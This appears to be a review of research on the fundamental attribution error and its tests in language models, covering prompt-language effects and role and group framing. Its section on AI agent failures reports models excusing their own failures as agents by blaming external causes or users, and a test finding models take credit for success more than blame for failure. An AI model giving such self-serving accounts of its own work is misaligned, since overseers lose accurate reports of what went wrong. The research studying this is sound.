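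An observer might arrive at a judgement of 0.70 in several ways. They may have believed from the start that about two thirds of the staff were dishonest. Or they may have believed that only 41 per cent of honest employees would give in, in which case they reasoned correctly from a wrong estimate. Only an observer who accepts all the figures above and still says 0.70 has made a mistake in reasoning. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask people what they expect others to do, as well as what they infer about the person.

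### Testing the claim that the bias is rational

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that the classic experiments held people to the wrong standard. Readers should infer nothing from an assigned essay only if practically everyone writes what they are told to. They developed this argument from an earlier paper, *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*. Their model gives the probability a that someone performs an act as

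log(a ÷ (1 − a)) = s + d

where d is the strength of the person's disposition towards the act and s is the push from the situation. If both are zero, the person is as likely to act as not. Walker and colleagues assume that being assigned a side has a strength of 2, so a student with no opinion writes the assigned essay 88 per cent of the time. They also assume that opinions vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A student who is one standard deviation against the assigned side would then write the essay only 38 per cent of the time. Because such students often refuse, an essay that does get written is some evidence about its writer.

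With these assumptions, an ideal reader's judgements follow the same pattern as those of Jones and Harris's readers, inferring less from an assigned essay than from a chosen one, but still something. The inference practically disappears only when compliance exceeds about 98 per cent.

The model also explains two results that a simple preference for explanations based on character does not. In a 1982 experiment by George Quattrone, readers who knew that a writer supported legalising marijuana still inferred that the experimenter had pressured the writer to argue for it. Readers with a bias towards dispositions should have found the writer's opinion a sufficient explanation. In a 1971 experiment by Jones and colleagues, readers of a weak essay on an assigned side inferred that its writer held the opposite view. This is sensible, because someone who agreed with the assigned side would probably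 have argued for it better.

Walker and colleagues compare only the pattern of ratings, because it is unclear how readers turn a belief into a number on a scale. Working backwards from the ratings through their model still gives a rough test. The table shows what readers would have had to expect of students who disagreed with the assigned side for the readers' ratings to be sound inferences. The calculation keeps the assumed spread of opinions and treats supporters and opponents as equally common.

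| Readers | Share of the gap that remained when the side was assigned | Opponents whom readers would have to expect to write the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Duke students, 1967 | 50% | about 60% |
| Sogang students | 69% | about 45% |
| Michigan students | 95% | about 20% |

Gilbert and Malone call compliance with such requests very high, but Walker and colleagues report that about 67 per cent of the students in Steven Sherman's study wrote the essay. By that standard, the Duke readers were close to correct, the Sogang readers inferred somewhat too much, and the Michigan readers inferred far too much. These figures are only approximate, and supporters of Castro were surely less common than opponents at Duke in 1967. A persuasive essay would also justify a stronger inference, which could excuse some of the Michigan ratings.

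The Michigan readers' judgements would make sense if they greatly underestimated how likely people are to comply, as Sherman's students did when they predicted their own behaviour. But Walker and colleagues say that attributing the ratings to a mistaken belief about how strongly situations affect behaviour would only rename the bias. Their defence therefore works well for the original experiment but poorly for the Michigan one.

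Michael Morris and Richard Larrick tested the idea more directly in 1995. They repeated the Castro experiment and also asked readers how likely supporters and opponents were to write each essay. The readers' inferences were consistent with these estimates, which is good evidence that they reasoned soundly. On average, they expected 85 per cent of people to comply. If that figure refers to all students, only about 40 per cent of the gap should remain under the model, so readers like those at Duke would have inferred a little too much.

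Other findings are harder to explain as sound reasoning. In Gilbert, Pelham and Krull's distraction experiment, distracted and undistracted viewers had the same information about why a woman looked anxious but judged her differently, so at least one group was wrong. Walker and colleagues set such experiments aside because the researchers assumed the bias existed and did not try to establish it. They also leave out the quiz game, which would require a model of several people at once. They therefore show that some inference from constrained behaviour is reasonable, but not that people usually infer the right amount.

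The same reasoning applies to the difference between Korean and American readers. If the two groups expect different rates of compliance, both could be right about their own country, because students in Seoul may follow a teacher's instructions more often than students in Michigan. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers in each country how many students would write the essay, and measure how many actually do.

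## The same vignettes given to models in English and Chinese

If a picture of the Great Wall can change how a bilingual student explains a fish's movements, the language of a question might change how a language model explains a person's behaviour. This is easier to test in models than in people from two countries, because a researcher can give one model the same vignette in English and Chinese, changing only the text. The translation may still alter the vignette's meaning.

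Three studies have given attribution vignettes to models in both English and Chinese, and their results conflict on whether the language affects the answers. A difference would not mean that the model has an interdependent self or a holistic way of seeing, because models learn from text that people wrote. If Chinese writers mention circumstances more often than English writers do, a model may simply continue a Chinese prompt in the same way.

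### Twelve vignettes and two models

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) and to ERNIE 3.5, made by the Chinese company Baidu. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), they collected 100 answers in English and 100 in Chinese for each test. They reset the model after each answer so that it could not influence later ones.

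In the attribution test, the models read 12 vignettes and rated how much each person's behaviour came from personality and how much from the environment. They gave more weight to the environment when tested in Chinese and more to personality when tested in English. Psychologists had reported the same difference between Chinese and American people.

Two other tests of thinking style showed the same pattern. One used the argument that everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and therefore cigarettes are healthy. The models more often accepted this as valid in English and more often rejected it as implausible in Chinese. In the other, they estimated the chance of future changes, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults, and gave higher estimates in Chinese. Psychologists associate both rejecting such arguments as implausible and expecting more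 change with holistic thinking.

Zhang and Lu called the effects "medium to large by behavioral science standards" in an interview for *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026). Psychologists usually call a d of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but those labels come from research on people. For a model, d depends on the spread among its repeated answers, which changes with the temperature. A shift of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale gives a d of 0.2 if the answers have a standard deviation of 1, but a d of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The shift in scale points is therefore a better measure than d of how much a model's explanations changed.

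Lu and colleagues also added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China" to the English prompts, and the answers moved towards those given in Chinese. So the models could produce the more situational pattern in English when the prompt suggested China. Writing the prompt in Chinese may work in a similar way, as a hint about the kind of person whose answer is wanted.

### Thirty vignettes and eight models

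Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, used between 4 and 12 items per test, and released neither the items nor the prompts. Many of the items came from published scales, which may have been in the models' training data. Sun and Wang say this problem is smallest for the attribution test, the only one of the seven to use unpublished items. The training data could still have included the published claim that Chinese people attribute behaviour to circumstances.

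They also accused Lu and colleagues of mistaking statistical mimicry for cognition. The two teams are closer on this than that suggests. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they do not think AI "possesses" culture as people do, and that the tendencies probably reflect patterns in the training text. The more useful disagreement is over whether those tendencies appear reliably.

Sun and Wang assembled their own set of 30 vignettes, each with four statements, drawing on the scale that Kitayama's team used in 2006. They tested four models from American companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four from Chinese companies (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3). Each model rated every statement from 1 to 7 in English and in Chinese, at a temperature of 0. Averaged over the eight models, the ratings were only 0.023 points higher in Chinese (d = 0.02, p = 0.24).

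Sun and Wang concluded that prompt language has almost no effect, but their average combines five models whose ratings hardly changed with three whose ratings did. Qwen3's ratings were 0.567 points higher in Chinese (d = 0.54), while those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 were 0.183 and 0.175 points lower (d = −0.19 and −0.17). Without Qwen3, the overall difference would have been −0.05 instead of +0.02. The near-zero average is therefore a poor summary of the results. The results do support Sun and Wang's narrower point that a model's country of origin does not predict how it responds to prompt language.

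### Which ratings went into the average

It is unclear what "higher" means in these results, because Sun and Wang seem to have averaged all four statements instead of calculating an attribution index.

The published figures show in two ways that the paired t-tests treated each statement's rating as a separate observation, instead of using one index per vignette. First, ERNIE's t of 3.040 gives the published p of 0.0029 with 119 degrees of freedom. A paired t-test has one fewer degree of freedom than it has pairs, so there were 120 pairs, or 30 vignettes times four statements. With one index per vignette, there would have been 29 degrees of freedom and p would have been 0.005. Second, because the ratings are whole numbers, an average of 120 of them changes in steps of 1/120, or 0.0083, and DeepSeek's published difference of −0.008 is exactly one step. An index averaged over 30 vignettes can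 only change in steps of 1/60, or 0.017.

Pooling would be harmless if Sun and Wang had first reversed the situational ratings, replacing each rating r with 8 − r. The average of the four statements would then equal 4 plus half the attribution index, and doubling a published difference would give the change in the index. If they had reversed the dispositional ratings instead, the sign would flip. The table shows what their results would mean in each case.

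| Model | Published difference (Chinese minus English) | Change in index if situational ratings were reversed | Change in index if dispositional ratings were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | +0.567 | +1.13 | −1.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.033 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.008 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.025 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.025 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
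| ERNIE 4.5 | −0.175 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.183 | −0.37 | +0.37 |

If Sun and Wang reversed the situational ratings, GPT and ERNIE both became more situational in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues found in older models from the same two families. Qwen3 would then be a large exception. If they reversed the dispositional ratings, only Qwen3 fits the original finding.

However, Sun and Wang do not mention reversing anything. If they didn't reverse anything, the published differences are almost no evidence about attribution, because Qwen3 may just have agreed more in Chinese with statements about both the person and the situation.

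The five models that seemed not to respond to language could then have responded quite strongly. Claude's average changed by only 0.025 points, but its t-value implies that the differences between its paired ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.56. That is large enough for its dispositional ratings to have fallen by half a point in Chinese and its situational ratings to have risen by half a point, which would have lowered the index by a whole point. The real change was probably much smaller, since a shift that large would leave little room for any other variation in the ratings, but the published average doesn't rule out a whole-point fall.

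Sun and Wang mention a further analysis that grouped answers as dispositional or situational, but they report no figures from it. They have published their data, so anyone can calculate the index for each model.

### What the models were told

Sun and Wang also print a summary of their prompt. It seems to combine two of their experiments, because it describes a task about whether relationships improve and then gives instructions for rating four statements. Those instructions refer to personal and environmental influences, so they probably come from the attribution experiment.

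The models had to base their ratings solely on the scenario and make no assumptions about unstated details, including "personality traits, or environmental conditions". If a scenario lacked the detail to judge a statement, they had to answer 4, the neutral rating. This is a strange instruction for a test of attribution, because the test measures inferences about such unstated details. For example, readers may conclude that a baseball player who holds free camps for children is generous, even if the vignette doesn't describe his character. A model that followed the instruction strictly would give 4 to every statement in both languages, so no language effect could appear.

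Judging by the published effect sizes, the models' ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, so many of them were not 4. The instruction may still have shrunk any difference between languages. Sun and Wang got much the same results with a second version of the prompt, but that version removed only the description of the model's role and kept the instructions.

They also asked for a short reason with each rating, to encourage more deliberate answers. But in their printed example, the score comes before the reason. A model writes its answer in order, so a reason written after the score cannot affect it, except in models that work through a problem before they begin to answer.

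A larger uncertainty is whether the models were told to answer as a Chinese person. Sun and Wang's overview of the attribution experiment describes scenarios in English and Chinese, "instructing to respond as an 'average Chinese person'". The printed prompt contains no such instruction and tells models not to assume a cultural background. If the models had this persona in both languages, we would expect little difference between the languages, because Lu and colleagues found that a similar persona moved the English answers towards the Chinese ones. If they had it only in Chinese, any difference could come from the persona instead of the language. If they never had it, the overview contains a mistake, and the experiment is a fairer test of the effect of language.

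*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a study of advice, avoids this ambiguity by giving prompts in English and a local language, each with and without a country's name. The same four combinations would work for attribution vignettes.

Sun and Wang submitted their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. They say the journal declined because the submission did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions" to the extent it required. The decision is easier to defend for the attribution experiment than for the critique as a whole. A pooled average does not test the original claim about attribution, but the complaints about unreleased materials and a narrow choice of models are valid regardless of the replication's results.

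Lu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. In the interview with Dolan, three months after the critique appeared, Zhang and Lu said they expected similar patterns in other models but advised caution in generalising beyond the two versions they had tested. Other researchers still rely on the original result. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), a study of whether models can detect stereotypes, cites it as evidence that prompting a model in a culture's dominant language makes its text more aligned with that culture.

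### One late colleague and ten causes

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a single vignette about a team with an important project and a member who keeps arriving late. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 rated ten possible causes from 1 to 7. Hu and colleagues averaged some of the ratings into a score for individual causes and others into a score for collective causes. They collected 100 answers from each model in each language, at a temperature of 1.

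The table gives the averages by language and by model. Its last column is the individual score minus the collective score.

| | Individual causes | Collective causes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompts, both models | 4.68 | 3.05 | 1.63 |
| English prompts, both models | 4.74 | 2.93 | 1.81 |
| ERNIE 4.5, both languages | 4.75 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| GPT-4o, both languages | 4.67 | 2.81 | 1.86 |

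Chinese prompts lowered the individual score by 0.06 points (d = 0.23) and raised the collective score by 0.12 (d = 0.34). Both changes are small and in the direction that research on people would predict. The individual score was more than 1.5 points higher than the collective score in both languages, so the models' explanations remained person-centred in Chinese, though very slightly less strongly.

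Even the small effect on individual causes came only from ERNIE, which scored 4.66 in Chinese and 4.84 in English. GPT-4o scored 4.70 in Chinese and 4.65 in English, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hu and colleagues do not give collective scores for each model and language, so it is unclear whether ERNIE was also responsible for the effect on collective causes.

Effect sizes for models can be misleading. The shift here was only 0.06 points, but it gave a d of 0.23 because repeated answers about the same colleague had a standard deviation of just 0.28. In Sun and Wang's experiment, where the ratings covered 30 vignettes and had a standard deviation of about one point, the same shift would have given a d of 0.06.

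Hu and colleagues took the vignette from Menon and colleagues. Its collective explanation blames the character of the group, so the study tests whether language changes which actor a model blames. It does not test whether language makes a model give more weight to circumstances, such as a broken-down train, so subtracting the collective score from the individual one does not give the attribution index.

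The translation may also explain part of the result. In the English version, "one coworker", called Z, "consistently" shows up late. In the Chinese version, the latecomer is called Xiao Li, an ordinary way to refer to a younger colleague surnamed Li, and is described as a member of the group who is late *jīngcháng*, or "often". Consistent lateness is slightly better evidence of a lasting trait than frequent lateness, and calling someone a member of the group draws a little more attention to the group. Neither difference matters much by itself, but the shift is only 0.06 points, so small differences in wording could account for some of it.

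*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* found the same problem by translating its Chinese wording back into English. It compared how models rate humans and AI systems on qualities such as creativity and emotional perceptiveness. The gap between the ratings of humans and AI on emotional perceptiveness was clear in English but absent in Chinese. However, the Chinese phrase meant being considerate of others more than being sensitive to their emotions, so the models may have been rating a different quality. The back-translation showed no change in meaning for intrinsic worth, and the gap on that quality still differed between the two languages, but by less than half as much.

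### "Machine culture"

Hu and colleagues propose that models have a "machine culture" of their own. By this they mean regular patterns that come from mixing text from many cultures and from later training on human feedback, which rewards a model for sounding helpful. They do not mean that models hold beliefs or values. They used all eight of their tasks, including the attribution vignette, to argue against two common assumptions: that a model reflects the culture of the people who built it, and that it switches cultural frames with the language, as a bilingual person does.

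Several results support their case against the two assumptions. In one task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians tend to prefer pairs based on a relationship, such as the seagull and the sky, while Americans more often pair the two animals. GPT-4o, the American model, made more relational choices overall than ERNIE. Its score was higher in Chinese (8.90) than in English (7.30), as expected from frame switching, but ERNIE's was lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78). Hu and colleagues report no overall effect of language on this task, with average scores of 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, but language strongly affected each model, in opposite directions.

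In another task, ERNIE mentioned more background objects when it described a picture in English than in Chinese (13.06 versus 11.56), the reverse of the pattern in people. When Hu and colleagues asked it in English how often it would ideally feel calm, peaceful emotions, it gave the highest rating in all 100 answers. They call this "service persona camouflage" because they think training for helpfulness has covered up any cultural preference with uniform cheerfulness.

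The attribution results fit the argument less well than Hu and colleagues suggest. ERNIE rated both individual and collective causes higher than GPT-4o did, which they say contradicts a trade-off found in people. But people don't reliably make that trade-off. In Norenzayan's first sample, agreement that personality determines behaviour was almost unrelated to agreement that situations do. ERNIE may simply give higher ratings in general. Subtracting the collective score from the individual score removes any such difference, and ERNIE then favours individual causes by a smaller margin than GPT-4o does. On this task, both the Chinese model and the Chinese prompts differ from their American and English counterparts in the direction expected from research on people.

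People are also inconsistent across tasks. Kitayama's team found that people's scores on different cultural measures were practically unrelated within each country. But average differences between groups of people were mostly in the expected direction, while the average effects of prompt language on the models in Hu and colleagues' tasks were often in the opposite direction.

The explanation of where the patterns come from is mostly conjecture. To show that training on human feedback hides cultural differences, researchers would have to compare a model before and after that training. Hu and colleagues compared two finished models from different companies, and they acknowledge that they did not compare versions of the same model or vary the wording of their prompts. Calling the results a culture adds little to the observation that each model has its own response patterns, which vary with the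 task and the language.

They do have indirect support from research on what happens inside models. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* says that neither model in Lu and colleagues' study translates between languages before responding. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models nevertheless represent the same concept in different languages in largely the same parts of the network. If so, a Chinese prompt does not draw on a separate set of Chinese concepts. But the prompt's language could still affect the answer, since a model that represents "character" and "circumstances" identically in both languages might still be more likely to choose one of them as an explanation in Chinese than in English.

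### What each design can show

The three studies use the same two languages but differ in almost everything else, so their results contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

| | Lu and colleagues | Sun and Wang | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | 12 | 30 | 1 |
| Models | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Answers per model in each language | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Temperature | 0, according to Sun and Wang | 0 | 1 |
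| Causes rated | Personality and environment | Person and situation | Individual and group |
| Result in Chinese | More situational | No overall change in the pooled ratings | Slightly less individual, slightly more collective |

A hundred answers to one vignette give a precise estimate of how a model responds to that vignette, but not of how it would respond to others. Suppose the true effect of language varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual answers to a story in each language also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average effect, as an estimate for stories in general, would then be about 0.15 with 12 vignettes and 100 answers each, 0.16 with 30 vignettes and one answer each, and 0.5 with one vignette and 100 answers. On these assumptions, Sun and Wang's stories are about as informative as Lu and colleagues', despite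 far fewer answers. Hu and colleagues used one vignette, about a person who arrives late, so their result applies only to that story.

The original study is therefore the best evidence that prompt language can affect attribution in the direction found in people. It used several vignettes, apparently kept the two kinds of cause separate, and found the effect in two models. But it tested versions of GPT-4 and ERNIE that newer models replaced long ago, and other researchers could not check the translations because the vignettes were not public. Sun and Wang have a better sample of models and more open data, but their published analysis probably does not measure attribution. Hu and colleagues found a real but almost unnoticeable effect in GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, which is useful for judging how large the effect might be.

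None of the three teams gave its own items to Chinese and American people. They compared only the direction of the models' answers with older findings, so they cannot tell whether a shift in those answers is smaller than the human difference, about the same or larger.

### Newer models and other languages

No later study seems to have repeated the attribution test with newer models. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in subject. It asked 32 models, in Chinese and English, how responsible people were for bad outcomes and how much they were to blame. In one vignette, a general orders a strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader picks the one where workers are cleaning. The general does not know the workers are there, but the soldier who carries out the order does.

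Two psychology experts had judged each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. The most accurate model, Grok 4.3, matched them 58 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues wanted to know how well models agreed with the experts. They did not set out to test whether models excuse people more readily in Chinese, and blame is a poor indicator of attribution anyway.

One of their experiments nevertheless bears on whether models take account of situations at all. In five smaller models, they located internal activity associated with acting voluntarily, meaning free of coercion, authority or situational pressure. At some depths in all five models, strengthening this activity made the models' judgements harsher and weakening it made them milder, as theories of human attribution predict. So these models seem to use information about constraint, but the experiment does not show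 whether they give it too little weight, as people do when they make the fundamental attribution error.

Other work suggests that the three attribution studies combined two effects, that of the language a story is written in and that of the language the model reasons in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two independently, using English and Chinese. Nine models judged personal dilemmas, such as that of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. Changing the language of the story shifted their verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted them by 7.2. The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, so this persona might explain some of the larger effect, and Li and colleagues added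 a control experiment to check for this.

If attribution works in the same way, a test that collects only a numerical rating may miss much of the effect, because the model does little or no reasoning in Chinese before it answers. Researchers could check this by having the model give its reasons before the rating, in a language they specify.

Prompting a model in Chinese may change its answers without making them more like those of Chinese speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models on moral judgements in six languages. The models' judgements differed considerably between languages, but they generally matched people's judgements best when the prompts were in English, even when the people were Chinese speakers. Some of the difference between languages may therefore arise because models are less capable outside English. If a model interprets a Chinese vignette less accurately,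 its ratings could move towards the middle of the scale, which might look like a more situational style of attribution.

Prompt language does affect newer models on some tasks, though Sun and Wang's results might suggest otherwise. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared English prompts with prompts in the local languages of 16 societies. Prompting in the local language recovered 23 per cent of the cultural variation missing from GPT-5's English answers, and 53 per cent for the later GPT-5.4. However, *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) found that models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 interpreted words such as "this" and "that" the same way in Chinese and English, although human speakers of the two languages differ.

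A model that makes similar attributions in English and Chinese can still judge people differently in the two languages on other subjects. GPT-4o's individual attributions barely changed in Hu and colleagues' study, but in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), it gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese than in English on six of seven measures of attitudes to mental illness. On the measure that used vignettes, its average score was 2.91 in Chinese and 2.58 in English.

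There is less evidence from languages other than Chinese, and it concerns attention more than attribution. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o wrote more holistic picture captions in Japanese than in English, while its Spanish captions resembled the English ones. Psychologists usually call Latin American populations collectivist, so if collectivism explained the difference, the Spanish captions might have been closer to the Japanese ones. However, much Spanish text comes from Spain, and captioning a picture is very different from explaining behaviour. Attribution vignettes in Japanese, Korean and Hindi would be a more direct test, since much of the human evidence comes from Japan, Korea and India.

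## Tests that change who acts, who judges and which group is judged

Some researchers keep the language and event of a vignette the same and change the people. They tell the model that it committed the act, or they give the person in the story another name, sex or nationality. Such experiments can show whether a model applies the same standard to everyone. But even-handed answers do not rule out the fundamental attribution error, because the model could be giving too much weight to character in every case.

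### The model as actor and as observer

One early test is named after the fundamental attribution error but measures whether a model explains an action differently as actor and as observer. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) included it in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 management stories for each bias. In the attribution test, the model reads about a controversial action. One version casts the model as the person who acted, and the other as someone who watched. In both versions, the model chooses between the same two explanations, one dispositional and one situational, on a seven-point scale. The score is highest when the model picks the situational explanation as actor and the dispositional one as observer.

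If 7 stands for a fully dispositional answer, the form of the score that Malberg and colleagues use most often is

score = (rating as observer − rating as actor) ÷ the larger of the two ratings

Three invented models show what this formula rewards.

| | Rating as actor | Rating as observer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames character whoever acted | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Blames circumstances whoever acted | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
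| Blames character, but less in its own case | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |

The first model is the most likely of the three to make the fundamental attribution error, but it scores zero. The second rarely attributes behavior to character, yet it has the highest score. The formula therefore measures actor-observer asymmetry, not the fundamental attribution error. Only the observer's ratings could be evidence of that error, and only if the circumstances in the story were enough to explain the act.

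GPT-4o scored 0.18 on the actor-observer test, the score a model would get if it gave ratings of about 4.1 as actor and 5 as observer. In a separate test, Malberg and colleagues told the models that they had succeeded or failed at a task and asked how far internal factors explained the result. GPT-4o scored 0.59, so it took credit for success much more readily than blame for failure. The same self-serving tendency may explain the 0.18, since people usually want to excuse their own controversial actions. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in this study, and its main value now is as a warning that a test named for one bias may measure another.

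### Failures by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often together with a person or other agents. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of 200 failures by such agents. In half of them the agent worked for a human user, and in the other half it carried out another agent's plan. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause of each failure open. In one record, for example, "clean up" could reasonably mean two different things.

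Each model judged every record twice, prompted once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor. Each time, it had to choose between a cause internal to the agent, such as a bug or a misreading, and an external one, such as a vague request. In 5 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of record, the model showed the expected asymmetry: it chose the external cause as agent and the internal one as auditor. The reverse appeared in 1 to 10 per cent.

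The reverse cases matter because a model that was just unsure would switch in both directions about equally often. The table shows how often each model blamed the agent from each role, calculated from the published counts. Since there were 100 records of each kind, the figures are also percentages.

| Model | Human user: as agent | Human user: as auditor | Other agent: as agent | Other agent: as auditor |
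|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |

Every model blamed the agent more often when the model was the auditor. The difference was smallest for GPT-5.1 when a human user was involved. It comes from six records in which the model switched, five in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

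GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both roles in 94 per cent of the human-user records, which left few cases that could show the expected asymmetry. This explains its low figure better than Li and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models show less asymmetry, which the two-agent cases do not support. In those cases, GPT-5.1 showed the expected asymmetry 23 per cent of the time, the same rate as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

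The model behind that 94 per cent blamed the agent from both roles in only 42 per cent of the records with two agents, so its apparent preference for internal causes seems to depend on who else it could blame. Training that rewards deference to users might produce this pattern, though Li and colleagues leave the cause open. The two sets of records also contain different failures, and GPT-5.1 may have written human-user records in which the agent really was more at fault.

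Malle's meta-analysis found an average actor-observer asymmetry close to zero in people, although Li and colleagues cite it when describing the asymmetry as well established. The asymmetry does hold in people for failures, the only cases Li and colleagues test. Without successes for comparison, we can't tell whether the models treat actors and observers differently in general or only excuse the actor when something has gone wrong.

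These results are weak evidence of how models judge people. The study counts misreading a request as an internal cause, but a misreading need not reflect a lasting trait. The external cause, such as a vague request, is often someone else's mistake. The models were therefore mostly dividing blame between two parties and rarely weighing character against circumstances.

A few words about the model's role can change how it explains an otherwise identical text, and this finding does carry over to vignettes about people. Human actors and observers usually know different things. The colleague who was late saw the train stop, for example, while the people waiting in the meeting room did not. The models had the same record in both roles, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain why their explanations differed. A comparison between a model and human observers therefore needs a prompt that doesn't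 cast the model as the person in the story.

### When the cause of the failure is known

The ambiguous records have no right answer, so they cannot show which role led to better judgements. Li and colleagues also built cases with a right answer. An agent had to answer a question about financial data using passages from an earlier search. A wrong answer had an external cause if the search had missed a passage the agent needed, and an internal cause if the passages were sufficient. Some answers were correct, and the model had to recognise those too.

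Untrained models did poorly. Li and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge each case both as a defensive agent and as a critical reviewer. It identified the cause correctly 54.9 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "internal" would have been right 42 per cent of the time. It showed the expected asymmetry in 14.7 per cent of cases, so its role affected which mistakes it made.

Li and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to state the explanation that its role suggests, check it against the evidence, and then decide. The trained model identified 71.2 per cent of the causes, and its asymmetry was 5.4 per cent. Without this training, prompting Qwen3-4B to follow the same three steps lowered its asymmetry from 22.7 to 14.1 per cent.

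This resembles the two-stage model of human judgement, in which an observer first makes an inference and then corrects it. But the training also rewarded the model for naming the right cause, and without that reward the asymmetry was 16.8 per cent. The improvement may therefore come more from practice with correct answers than from checking a first explanation.

### A bias against a group and a lean towards disposition

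Thomas Pettigrew named the ultimate attribution error in 1979. He argued that people blame an outsider's bad behaviour on character but explain away good behaviour as luck, special advantage, unusual effort or the situation, and that they judge members of their own group more kindly. Miles Hewstone's 1990 review of 19 studies found only limited support for this account.

A general preference for dispositional explanations is separate, and a model can have either without the other. The table gives invented attribution indexes for two models that explain the successes and failures of two groups.

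| | Group A succeeds | Group A fails | Group B succeeds | Group B fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Model 1 favours disposition for everybody and treats the groups alike. Model 2 has no preference on average, but it credits group A for success and blames group B for failure, so an average over all the stories would not show its bias. To measure that bias, a researcher can subtract each group's index for success from its index for failure and then compare the groups. For model 2 the results are 0.6 for group B and −0.6 for group A, a gap of 1.2. For model 1 the gap is zero, so this comparison would not show its lean towards disposition.

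A model has no group of its own, so it has no obvious outsiders. Researchers instead look for groups that it treats worse than others.

### Talent, effort, difficulty and luck

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three models to explain people's successes and failures in ten areas of life, including school, sport, health care and work. In one story, Wei, who is Chinese, wins a national mathematics competition. In others, Amina comes top of her programming class or fails it. The researchers varied the person's sex and also their race, religion or nationality, using typical names as cues. They used about 140,000 prompts, covering 6 racial groups, 6 religions and 15 nationalities.

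The models could explain each result by effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The score uses the probabilities that a model gives to the four answers:

d = (P(effort) + P(ability)) − (P(difficulty) + P(luck))

If a model gives effort 0.4, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.3 and luck 0.1, d is (0.4 + 0.2) − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2. This score is close to an attribution index, except that it counts effort alongside ability, and low effort before one exam is hardly a lasting trait. A model that says a girl won through hard work and a boy through talent gets the same d for both, although talent is a stronger reason to expect future success. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that separating effort from ability could reveal stereotypes that their score hides.

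The models differed widely in which causes they favoured. Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest, mostly attributed both success and failure to difficulty and luck. Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B relied most on effort and least on difficulty. Whether language models appear to favour internal or external causes therefore depends heavily on which model a researcher tests. These results can't show that size explains the difference, because there are only three models and they come from different developers.

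The clearest differences were between women and men. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups. The models often attributed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to internal causes. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their results don't fit this pattern neatly. French and German people are not usually considered marginalised, and White men, like Black men, received mostly external explanations.

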